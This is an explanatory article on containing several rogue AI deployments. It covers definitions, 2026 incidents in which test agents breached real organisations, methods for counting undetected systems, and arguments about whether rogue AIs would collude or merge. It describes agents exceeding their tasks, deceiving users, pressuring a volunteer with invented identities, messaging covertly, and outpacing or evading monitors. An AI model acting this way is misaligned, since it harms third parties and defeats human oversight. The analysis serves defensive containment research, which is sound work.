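# Containing several uncoordinated AI systems or rogue deployments

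## What rogue deployments are and what containing several of them means

Containing several uncoordinated AI systems is a problem in AI safety and governance that arises when a controlling authority (a company that develops AI, a state or an international organisation) faces more than one AI system acting without permission at the same time. Containment means keeping such a system from acting, spreading or gaining resources outside permitted limits, and shutting it down if it does. Besides finding and removing each system, an authority facing several has to know how many there are, whether they would help each other, and whether removing one makes the rest easier or harder to remove. Work on these questions draws on computer security, game theory and organisation theory.

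Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI model to answer its guests. The model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, produced by training. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. When a guest opens a conversation, the chain's servers start a running copy of the model, called an instance, and on a busy evening four hundred instances of the same weights may be running at once. An instance that only writes replies is a chatbot. If the chain gives it tools to change bookings, charge cards or write to suppliers, it becomes an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as produce text. Before the agent serves real guests, engineers test it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with invented guests and cards, from which nothing the agent does should reach the outside.

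Software is easy to copy, so developers can spread the vast cost of training a model over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Easy copying also makes a model harder to get rid of. If the hotel chain ends all four hundred conversations, the model's file still exists and can be run again.

### Rogue deployments

Deploying a model means putting it to use, even if the only users are the developer's own staff. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (Buck Shlegeris, 2024) calls a deployment rogue if it lacks the developer's safety measures. These are whatever the developer applies to every use of the model to prevent harm, such as trusted monitoring, in which a weaker model reads over what the stronger one does. In the essay's examples, an AI system runs itself in its developer's data centre and hides what it is doing, an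 AI system copies its own weights to servers nobody monitors, or a thief runs stolen weights in his own data centre.

Shlegeris used the concept to sort catastrophes into two kinds. He used the word "catastrophe" only for the final outcome, such as an AI system amassing power or starting a war, so an escape from a data centre does not count. In a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, all the safety measures are in place the whole time, but nobody notices the problem until it is too late. In a catastrophe with a rogue deployment, something first goes wrong that lets the deployment begin, and the deployment then does the damage.

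The distinction matters because starting a rogue deployment could be much easier than causing a catastrophe directly. Shlegeris argues that a system not vastly more intelligent than people would need many actions to cause a catastrophe, since gaining wealth, weapons or influence on a global scale is hard, and each action gives the safety measures another chance to catch it. Starting a rogue deployment might take only a short program if the agent already has access to its own weights, and after that the safety measures lose most of their chances to catch it. He therefore wants developers to make two separate arguments for safety, one that the model will not directly cause a catastrophe while the safety measures are in place, and another that no rogue deployment will start during that time.

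A developer who has ruled out rogue deployments is not necessarily safe, as the replies to the essay made clear. Shlegeris listed ways an approved deployment could end in catastrophe, including an input that reliably fools the monitor and manipulation too subtle to show in any single answer. He also named a possible hole in his reasoning: a model might need only a few actions to sabotage the training of its successors, and it could take them without leaving its approved deployment. Joe Collman replied that the scheme was helpful as long as readers remember that "many actions" is no guarantee.

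Collman also doubted that the term has a clear boundary. He asked whether a safety measure counts as absent if it is switched on but the model has found a way round it. The reply was that this depends on the design of the whole system, and that a deployment is rogue when the model ends up running in a fundamentally different set-up from the one its developer designed. This settles the central cases, but a model that has got round its monitor inside the approved set-up may be just as free to act.

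METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a newer definition in its *Progress Report* (2026). Its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined agents inside four large AI companies, defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Shlegeris's definition depends on whether the safety measures are in place, while METR's depends on whether people know about the agents and have permitted them to run. The thief with the stolen weights runs a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense but, on a plain reading, not in METR's, because a human is in charge. An agent that keeps running after its task is over, while its monitor records every step but nobody reads the record, fits METR's definition but probably not Shlegeris's.

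METR's wording is better for counting because its unit is a set of agents. A thousand instances working together on one unauthorised project are one rogue deployment, while two unrelated agents that started separately are two. "Several" therefore refers to the number of separate sets, and the number of running instances can be a badly misleading guide to it, whether that number is large or small.

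Where a deployment runs makes a large difference to the authority. Internal deployments run on the developer's own computers, and external ones run on hardware the developer does not control. Shlegeris expected internal deployments to be harder to prevent. Weights are a big file, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the building, and may well notice a theft. But an AI agent doing research inside the company may need access to the weights for its ordinary work. Internal deployments are easier to end, though doing so is expensive, because the developer knows where the data centre is and can shut it all down. The developer cannot do this to an external deployment, and whoever runs it can retrain the model to remove its safety training.

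Rogue deployments also vary in size. Shlegeris imagined anything from ten processors for one hour to most of a data centre. Even the small version worried him, because it would allow thousands of unmonitored steps in search of a longer-lasting foothold. The culprit may be the AI system itself, an employee or an outside attacker, and his essay lists both an internal and an external route for each. Several rogue deployments therefore need not share an origin. For example, an employee's private copy and an outsider's hidden copy could sit in the same data centre with no connection between them.

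### Three senses of "uncoordinated"

A group of AI systems can be uncoordinated because its members lack a common aim, a channel of communication, or a joint plan. A group can lack any one of these while having the other two, as three invented cases show.

Suppose one rogue agent is trying to trade from a forgotten account and another is trying to finish a research task that its developer has cancelled. They have no common aim, and neither gains anything from the other's success. But they can exchange messages, and they agree to split the cost of a rented server and to warn each other of searches.

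If ten copies of one model receive the same goal and timetable, and engineers then cut every connection among them, each copy still does its part at the scheduled time because it still has the goal and the plan.

Finally, five copies have the same aim and can write to each other freely, and lack only a plan for who does what. As a result, three of them go after the same server and get in each other's way.

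Hammond and colleagues make a related distinction in their research on multi-agent systems. They call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion when agents cooperate in a setting where people do not want them to. The five copies are a case of miscoordination. The trader and the researcher collude, which in containment means that AI systems cooperate without their overseers' permission. Hammond and colleagues treat miscoordination as a fault because they write mostly about systems that people want to work well, but it helps an authority facing rogue systems.

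*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of agents, distinguishes miscoordination, which can be fixed with technical remedies such as communication standards and shared conventions, from conflict and collusion, which result from what the agents themselves stand to gain. The remedies are meant for designers, but rogue agents could presumably adopt them too. If rogue agents are uncoordinated only because they lack a communication channel or a shared plan, an authority should expect that to be temporary, since one successful exchange of messages might fix it. A difference in aims is more durable, though the trader and the researcher show that agents with different aims can still strike a bargain.

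Systems can also act together without coordinating in any of the three senses. In a correlated failure, several systems misbehave at once because they share weights, training or circumstances. From outside, this can look just like a conspiracy. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano describes simultaneous failures across many systems as AI systems "effectively" coordinating, which seems fair if the only concern is the damage. The remedies differ, though, because cutting the links between colluding agents may stop them but won't fix a flaw that every copy has.

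The authority hopes to defeat disunited systems in detail, a military term for using one's whole strength against each part of a divided opponent in turn. The lack of a communication channel, a shared plan or a common aim helps the authority in different ways. Without a channel, the other systems get no direct warning when one is removed. Without a plan, they are less likely to act at the same moment and stretch the authority's attention. Without a common aim, one system may have no reason to help another and might even benefit from its removal. An authority that has established only one of these conditions should not assume the benefits of the other two.

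### What would count as success

Containment of several systems has succeeded when the authority has found and stopped every one, made sure none can return, and done all this without unacceptable harm or expense.

Containing rogue deployments starts with finding them, which can be trivial or close to hopeless. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, compares two cases. In one, a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In the other, a system has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. The second case is harder largely because the number of copies is unknown, so an authority that has removed nine cannot tell from the removals alone whether there was a tenth.

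Ending a system's running instances stops it, but it may return because the weights outlast the instances, as they did at the hotel chain. To prevent this, the authority has to recover or destroy every unauthorised copy of the weights and close the gap through which the deployment began. A rogue deployment that depends entirely on the developer's servers, with no copy of the weights elsewhere, loses its model when the developer cuts it off.

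Containment has to cover every system, because a single remaining one that has both the weights and some computing power can make new copies. Removing nine systems out of ten may therefore achieve much less than nine tenths of the task. Partial removal isn't containment, but it can still be worth doing because it gains time and limits the harm meanwhile.

The criterion has to include the losses that containment causes. Otherwise it would be too easy to meet, at least for internal deployments, because a developer can always cut power to the building. Whether that is bearable depends on what else runs there and how bad the alternative is. A state that had to switch off every large data centre on its territory would face a different trade-off from a company closing one of its own for a week. The losses may also grow during the attempt. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to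 clean up but doesn't counteract the cleanup, whereas an AI system that seeks power would work against the people doing it.

### Why disunity is no safety in itself

Rogue systems at odds with one another may not hold each other in check in a way that keeps people secure. The main reason comes from Carlsmith, who writes that discussions of AI risk sometimes assume a unipolar outcome, in which a single system comes to dominate the world. He is concerned with the broader danger that nearly all people permanently lose power over their future, whether to one AI system or to many. In a multipolar outcome, many misaligned systems (systems whose objectives lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended) compete and cooperate among themselves, and people can still end up with no say. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who gain no power from the fact that humans quarrel constantly and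 no single person or institution rules the world.

He adds that nobody has to aim at the outcome. Misbehaviour by many uncoordinated systems can add up to catastrophe even if no single system causes it, somewhat as emissions from many sources together change the climate.

Carlsmith states some of the argument's limits. He calls the human position "tenuous" if basically all of the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways and those systems drive most scientific, technological and economic growth. A handful of rogue deployments in a world where most AI systems still do as people intend falls far short of those conditions. He also grants that a misaligned system would have to contend with other misaligned systems, and that people would have better defences by then, some of them built with AI. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, questions a different step. Showing that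 AI systems could seize vast power does not show that people would lose theirs. That further claim needs its own argument, which he thinks writers have comparatively neglected.

Carlsmith's point removes a reason for reassurance, but it doesn't prove that there is a danger. Rivalry among rogue systems may well help an authority remove them, since divided opponents are often easier to beat, but it doesn't protect people if the authority leaves the systems running and trusts them to keep each other busy.

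An authority trying to contain several rogue AI systems must make four decisions, each of which depends on the one before. First, it has to find the systems and estimate how many there are, because a plan for three is of little use against thirty. Next, it must judge whether they would combine, which determines whether it can deal with them one at a time or has to act against all of them at once. Then it can work out whether it could remove every one with the people, access and time available. Finally, it must decide who should act. Under central command, one body sees all reports and gives all orders, while in a distributed response many bodies detect rogue systems and act on their own authority, with or without shared rules. In a real emergency, the authority would probably have to revise its early decisions while acting on the later ones, especially its estimate of how many systems there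 are.

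## Finding rogue systems and telling how many there are

An authority facing rogue systems has to notice that AI agents are acting without permission, trace the activity to a model and whoever runs it, and work out how many systems are involved. Counting is harder than detection or attribution because one system may leave many suspicious traces, and several systems may be behind a single trace. Even an alert victim may need days for each step. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had found an autonomous agent in its systems. A joint statement attributed the intrusion to OpenAI's models five days later, and Hugging Face published a reconstruction of the intrusion six days after that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

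### Searching inside the AI companies

A developer searching its own data centres should have the best chance of finding a rogue deployment, since it owns the machines and keeps the records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the main evidence on how good that chance is. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and confidential information about how staff used agents and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report on all four after the companies had approved which confidential facts could appear. It assessed companies rather than single models so that it could repeat the assessment periodically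 without waiting for a product launch.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment. *Landmark new METR report* (80,000 Hours, 2026) explains that "small" here means enough computing power to run roughly one copy of a leading model. The motive is mundane, since agents work under limits on computing power and training rewards them for appearing to finish the task, which gives an agent running short a reason to take more. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. The most likely culprit in early 2026 was therefore an agent that was too intent on its assignment and had no larger scheme.

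METR judged that the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. An agent that tried would have to avoid serious mistakes for weeks while cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring recorded its activity. 80,000 Hours notes that a single inconsistency among those records could expose it. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, expected a model that tried anything substantial to be caught within days, or weeks at most.

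Catching every rogue deployment eventually is reassuring about any one of them, but less so about how many are running at a given moment. If a new one starts every week and the developer catches each after ten days, one or two will be running at any time.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents (including 21 from the system cards Anthropic publishes with new models), and two from companies in the assessment, which shared them anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it.

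This last finding is weaker than it looks, because an agent that had wiped its traces would probably not be in the collection. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. The 44 cases also don't show how often agents misbehave. METR picked its own 18 as the most interesting from a larger pool that included more than 100 cheating solutions, and Anthropic's share may be large only because Anthropic publishes more.

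METR describes the report's other limits in some detail. A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved its information for publication, so readers can't know whether only the four named participants started. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR flagged this only where it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also needs good relations with the companies, and it admits that it dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These limits don't overturn the main finding, which is about what agents were able to do, but they mean an authority could not use the report to tell how many rogue deployments there were.

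METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By early November it had published reviews of single companies but apparently no second report covering several. Its access differed between these reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive further data, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted. These newer terms make it easier to interpret a reviewer's failure to mention a problem, but a review of one company cannot show what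 is running at another.

### The separate breaches of 2026

In 2026, several organisations discovered agents acting without permission. Staff had started most of these agents for tests, so in METR's terms most were permitted deployments that took forbidden actions. These cases are still the best available evidence on how long unauthorised behaviour goes unnoticed.

Anthropic's case is the most worrying in this respect. Its models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a piece of secret data on a fictional network. The test machines belonged to a partner company, Irregular, and neither company knew they were connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each involving a different model and outside organisation. In four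 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live business data. Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model got into the third organisation's systems and stopped once it recognised that they were real.

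O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the hacks. Anthropic reviewed its records only because OpenAI had just disclosed a breach of its own. Developers that have never done such a review may have similar undetected incidents in their records.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to press a volunteer to approve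 it. The volunteer refused. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within about an hour. AISI still regards the alert as late, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

Meta has also reported a breach by its agents (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, 10 September). A case at Google involved three companies. In another case, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September. The table lists the date an organisation discovered the acts separately from the dates it told others, with a dash for missing dates.

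| Case (2026) | Unauthorised acts | Discovery | Affected parties told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| UK AISI: 10 of 122 runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | before 4 August | 4 August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – |

Anthropic took roughly three months to discover its earliest incident and another six days to make it public, based on the dates in Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations*. AISI took at most three days to discover its incident and another seven to announce it, based on Cyber Daily's date for the announcement. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the access and the notice to the government. Without a date of discovery, nobody can tell whether the access went unnoticed for most of that time or somebody knew and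 did not report it.

The two delays need different remedies. Better monitoring shortens the time to discovery, while only a duty or an incentive to report shortens the time from discovery to disclosure. The second delay can apparently be long. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did that its agents were using an old German-language wiki as a message board.

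The dates show that agents at different organisations acted without permission between April and the end of July 2026, apparently without contact across organisations. No single body saw all of this as it happened. Each organisation could at best count its own cases, and a state that wanted a national total in July would have needed figures that the organisations did not yet have.

### Estimating what a search has missed

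An authority could estimate the number of rogue deployments using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search a company's data centres independently. One finds 12 rogue deployments, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so its search seems to catch about half of what is there. If so, its 10 finds imply a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about four undetected.

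This works only if deployments found by one team are no more likely than others to be found by the second team. Two teams reading the same logs will tend to find the same careless systems and miss the same careful ones. The large overlap will then make the estimate too low, especially when some of the systems are good at hiding. With numbers this small, chance alone could also change the estimate by several deployments.

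A company can also estimate how many cases it has missed by planting known examples. Companies generally watch their models with monitors built on their own models, and 80,000 Hours describes feeding such a monitor invented records of misbehaviour to see whether it flags them. If the monitor flags 15 of 20 planted cases and has also found 6 real ones, there are probably about 8 real cases in total. This estimate depends on the planted cases resembling the real ones, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what the missed ones look like.

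A monitor can also miss misbehaviour because it doesn't cover all the traffic. METR estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. At the lower figure, a faultless monitor would still miss a quarter of all misbehaviour if it were spread evenly across the traffic. People can't easily check the rest themselves. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, according to Krishnan (2026), *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

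### What to count

These estimates assume that the authority can tell one system from two. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, show why it may not be able to. In their hypothetical, set in 2030, a householder lets his AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and works with a cluster of small open-source agents that survey nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist. An AI that identified itself as a particular build of the first company's model had approved the connection, but nobody admits to running that build.

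The number of AI actors in this story depends on how they are counted. The first agent and its seventeen copies might be one actor, since they began identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The agents running on the other company's model might be separate actors, or they might have worked so closely with the rest that the whole group counts as one.

An authority counting rogue systems can choose from at least four units: the instance, the weights, the account and the goal. In the AISI case, these give very different counts. Ten runs went wrong, which makes ten misbehaving agents, but only two models were involved. Counting accounts could overstate or understate the number of agents, because one agent made up several identities and later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also warns against reading the 19 actions as 19 incidents, because most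 belonged to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Anthropic's breaches involved at least six runs, three models and one faulty set-up.

Each of these counts is valid, and which one is useful depends on what the authority is about to do. To stop the activity immediately, it needs to know which instances are running and which accounts they use, though an agent that can copy itself may change the number of instances within minutes. To prevent the systems from being restarted later, it needs to know how many places hold unauthorized copies of the weights.

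To judge whether the systems would help one another, the authority has to count them by goal, which is the hardest count because logs don't record goals. AISI had the records of every run and still could not say with certainty when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. METR's unit, the set of agents, is hard to count for the same reason, since somebody has to work out whether two groups of agents are pursuing one project to decide whether they form one set.

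Arbel and colleagues split the problem of identity into "thin" and "thick" identification. Thin identification ties each action of an AI system to a human, much as banks have to establish who is behind a payment. Thick identification sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. Legal penalties depend on it, because penalizing the wrong system deters nobody. An authority trying to contain rogue systems needs thin identification to know whom to contact, and thick identification to know whether the system it has removed was the whole problem.

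Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property and make contracts, and each of its official acts would need a digital certificate that traces back to the owners. These certificates would provide thin identity. For thick identity, the proposal relies on self-interest. AI systems need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so the systems managing an A-corp would share control only with others that have the same goals. A-corps that were careless about this would lose their resources and disappear. Those that survived would each behave as one agent with one set of goals, so a court or regulator could count them.

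The argument may well work for AI systems that want to do lawful business, but rogue deployments are the least likely to register. A registry could still help find them if the law required suppliers of computing power to check certificates, because an agent without one would stand out. It would do little against a deployment that runs on a developer's own machines under an employee's permissions, or one that steals a valid certificate.

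### When copies fail together

Suppose the authority has established that 100 instances of one model are running, and wants to estimate how bad the worst days could be. Copies of one model are seldom independent, because an input that misleads one will often mislead the others. Incidents can therefore cluster, instead of arriving at the fairly even rate expected from independent instances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about society at large, arguing that if essential institutions depend on shared models, failures that would otherwise have stayed isolated may be correlated.

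Statisticians express this with an effective number, which they also use when a survey interviews several people from the same village. Let n be the number of instances, let each have the same variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of the average over all n is

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For m independent instances it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

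m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 instances and a correlation of 0.1, m is 100/10.9, so the instances vary like about 9 independent ones. Adding more instances hardly changes this, since m cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 here. With 1,000 instances and the same correlation, m is 9.9.

The correlation changes how incidents are spread across days but not their average number. If each instance has a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving on a given day, 100 instances produce an average of one incident a day, whatever r is. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day departs from the average, is about 1 if the instances are independent and about 3.3 if r is 0.1. With the higher correlation, quiet days and days with many incidents both become more common. If the authority sized its response team for the average day, the team would be idle on most days and too small for the days with many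 incidents.

The authority can't use the formula to count rogue deployments. An effective number of 9 does not mean there are nine systems, goals or conspiracies. The formula also can't distinguish a shared flaw from collusion, since both can produce the same correlation.

The average correlation between instances, r, also does not determine the chance that they all fail on the same day. If 99 instances fall into nine independent groups of eleven, and each group fails as a unit, r is about 0.1 and the effective number is 9, but the chance of all nine groups failing on one day is negligible. r is also about 0.1 if the instances are independent on nine days out of ten but on the tenth all depend on one shared input, which makes them all misbehave together 1 per cent of the time. In that case, all 99 fail together about one day in a thousand. An authority worried about catastrophe cares mostly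 about the chance of all the instances failing together, and a correlation measured over ordinary weeks may reveal very little about it.

There are few real data for estimating r. AISI's figures suggest that weights matter. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. But the runs weren't independent. One Mythos agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them, so some of the similarity between runs came from what that agent left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions also led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Shared weights, traces left by earlier agents and a common set-up can each produce correlated behaviour, and an authority that wants to stop it has to find out which of them is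 causing it.

Shared weights also help the authority. A sign that reveals one copy may reveal the rest, and a correction to the model reaches every instance the developer runs. When AISI found the first malicious act, it ended all the runs without first establishing which others had gone wrong. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models, then spent the following days reading the records. If a hundred rogue deployments were built on a hundred different models, the authority would have to study each one separately.

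But because the copies are alike, if one can resist a remedy, the others probably can too, and a monitor built on the same weights may overlook what the agents it watches are inclined to do. A shared remedy also works only on copies that are still alike. A stolen copy that the thief has retrained may no longer show the telltale sign or respond to the same correction.

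## Judging whether systems with different aims would combine against the authority

An authority that has found five rogue systems with different aims has to judge whether they would combine against it. If they would, removing the first may prompt the other four to act together. Unlike copies of one model, systems with different weights and aims would need some kind of agreement to combine. AI safety researchers have debated since at least 2008 how easily advanced systems could reach such an agreement. Most of the debate concerns systems far more capable than the agents that caused trouble in 2026, and it relies on reasoning and simple models because there is so little to observe.

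### What rivals could gain from a deal

Suppose one rogue system aims to prove theorems and another aims to design bridges. They have broken into the same 100 servers, and each could use all of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning and the fight wrecks 20 servers, so each would end up with 40 on average. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each more than 40. If the authority finds them fighting, they both get nothing, which makes a quick settlement even more attractive.

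Different aims therefore don't prevent two systems from making a deal, unless those aims are exactly opposed. If the first system wanted as many theorems proved as possible and the second wanted as few as possible, every gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, and neither would prefer an even chance of victory to having the authority shut both down. Systems that pick up their aims by accident will rarely be exact opposites. A developer might want to build opposed pairs on purpose, but nobody can yet specify a model's aims that precisely.

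The basic case for expecting rogue systems to combine is that if twenty very capable systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, at least one of them will probably find a way to cooperate. An authority that counts on betrayal is betting that none will, and the bet gets worse as the systems become more capable. The argument is weaker for agents of roughly human ability, since people with a lot to gain from a settlement still end up in wars and lawsuits.

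The argument also doesn't explain why the systems would side with each other rather than with the authority. The theorem prover could just as well offer to betray the bridge designer to the authority in return for 50 servers it is allowed to keep. Any two of the three parties could form an alliance, and the systems' unrelated aims don't make an alliance between them more likely than one with the authority.

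Being able to negotiate faster than the authority might help the systems combine against it. If the officials in charge meet once a day and the systems exchange thousands of messages in between, the systems can revise their bargain many times before the officials respond to its first version. The prover can use the officials' offer to get better terms from the designer, and by the next meeting the offer is out of date. The systems don't have to like or trust each other for this to happen, but they do need a channel that the authority hasn't cut. The authority can make up some of the difference in speed by letting a negotiator agree to terms immediately.

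Being able to predict each other might also lead systems to combine against the authority. Very capable systems may converge on similar ways of reasoning, in which case each could predict the other's decision by working out its own. In the extreme case, they could cooperate without communicating, because each concludes that whatever reasoning leads it to cooperate will lead the other to cooperate too. A system and a human official could not trust each other in this way, because the official reasons differently. Decision theorists disagree about whether this argument for cooperating is sound. Even if it is, a system has to be confident that the other thinks as it does, which is plausible for two copies of a model but much less so for models from two companies.

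The common hope that AI systems owned by many companies and governments will hold one another in check depends on each system staying on its owner's side. If systems belonging to rival owners sided with one another instead, their combined numbers and resources would have to be compared with those of all the people. Having many owners is therefore not enough to ensure safety, but this doesn't show that systems would in fact coordinate across owners. The usual reason for expecting them to is that developers train their models in similar ways, which may give the models similar aims. But people are formed in even more similar ways, and they still quarrel constantly.

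### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AI systems, like companies, can cooperate by either trading or merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one side knows something the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, because managers and staff don't always act in the owners' interest. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AI systems than to companies, because two AI systems could create a third to pursue both their aims. If they designed it correctly, the new system would have no private interests, so nobody would need to police it.

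Let U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each of the two systems. The successor could then try to maximise

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the two settle by bargaining. If w is one half, and extra servers bring both systems the same diminishing benefit, the successor gives 50 servers to theorems and 50 to bridges. To get there safely, the two systems could agree on a design, build the successor where both can watch, hand over their resources in small steps and shut down at the end. Small steps limit how much either could gain by cheating halfway.

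Dai returned to the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, partly to answer the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had argued that people should care mainly that future machines obey the law. He thought people could live comfortably alongside far more capable machines if the same law protected people's property and kept the peace among the machines. Dai replied that systems able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably achieve little.

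Dai also pointed out a disadvantage of making AI systems corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change them. A corrigible system apparently could not merge with one that refuses such control, so it would lose a competitive advantage. Dai saw this as a problem for developers, but it is partly good news for an authority trying to contain rogue systems, because a system that still accepts shutdown is a poor partner for one that doesn't and may well stay out of the coalition.

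The merging argument is weakest in assuming that systems could verify each other's aims. Today's models contain no written formula for their aims, only weights, and a system inspecting another's weights would be much like a person trying to judge a stranger's honesty from a brain scan. It could instead run a copy of the other system in a sandbox and watch what it does, but the copy may behave well because it suspects a test. A system able to prove its good faith might also be able to fake the proof. These objections are strong at present but would weaken if researchers learned to read a model's aims from its weights. Developers want that ability for safety, but rogue systems could also use it to check one another.

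AI systems will presumably get better at coordinating gradually, so the authority may see clumsy alliances before a merger. Those alliances would be a useful warning if anyone is watching for them, but the warning wouldn't stop later systems from merging.

### Why a conspiracy might not form

A conspiracy is easier to hold together if it has few members and can succeed without all of them, and if its members are alike, talk freely, deal with one another repeatedly and know that the others know all this. A developer who uses several AI systems to answer questions can make collusion harder by reversing most of these conditions, often for ordinary engineering reasons. It can use different models, limit which of them exchange messages, give each only the information its task requires and prevent them from remembering earlier questions. If one such arrangement reliably prevents collusion, the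 claim that advanced systems will inevitably collude is false.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies to systems still running within the developer's setup. A rogue deployment may have its own memory and internet connection. The number of rogue systems and their similarity to one another depend on which ones escaped. The only condition the authority can still influence may be what the systems know about each other. If the authority doesn't disclose how many it has found, a system that wants partners can't easily tell whether enough remain.

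Systems might also prefer to stay within the law. Trying to overthrow the authority is risky, and a system that does valuable work could get much of what it wants by selling that work. It may also want property rights to be secure for its own protection, because newer models will soon outclass it and will be free to rob it if the strong are already free to rob people. On this view, a large gap in power between AI systems and people makes an attack less likely, because the systems would have little to gain from attacking people they could outearn.

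Pessimists reply that a system could obey the law while it gathers strength and stop once nobody can enforce it. People might have little left to trade by then. Optimists answer that people could still live on what they own, as pensioners do. Whoever is right about the distant future, the argument fits rogue deployments badly, because they can't hold property or sign contracts in their own name, and they risk removal if they come forward. Still, the argument suggests that the authority could make a conspiracy less appealing by giving systems some lawful way to get part of what they want.

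Rivalry might also push systems to attack early and alone. For example, suppose a system seeks lasting control of everything, and its chance of defeating the authority is 2 per cent this year and doubles every year. The number of equally strong contenders, including itself, starts at one and triples every year. Its chance of ending up in control is its chance of defeating the authority divided by the number of contenders, which is 2 per cent now, 1.3 per cent next year and 0.9 per cent the year after. It does best by attacking at once, though it will almost certainly fail. If the number of contenders grew by only half each year, its chances would be 2, 2.7 and 3.6 per cent, and it would do better to wait.

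If many systems were in the hurried position, the authority would see a stream of hopeless attacks, each of which would serve as a warning. It might also receive tips, since a system can gain people's trust and help eliminate a rival by informing on it. If one system came close to winning, all the others would have a reason to help stop it.

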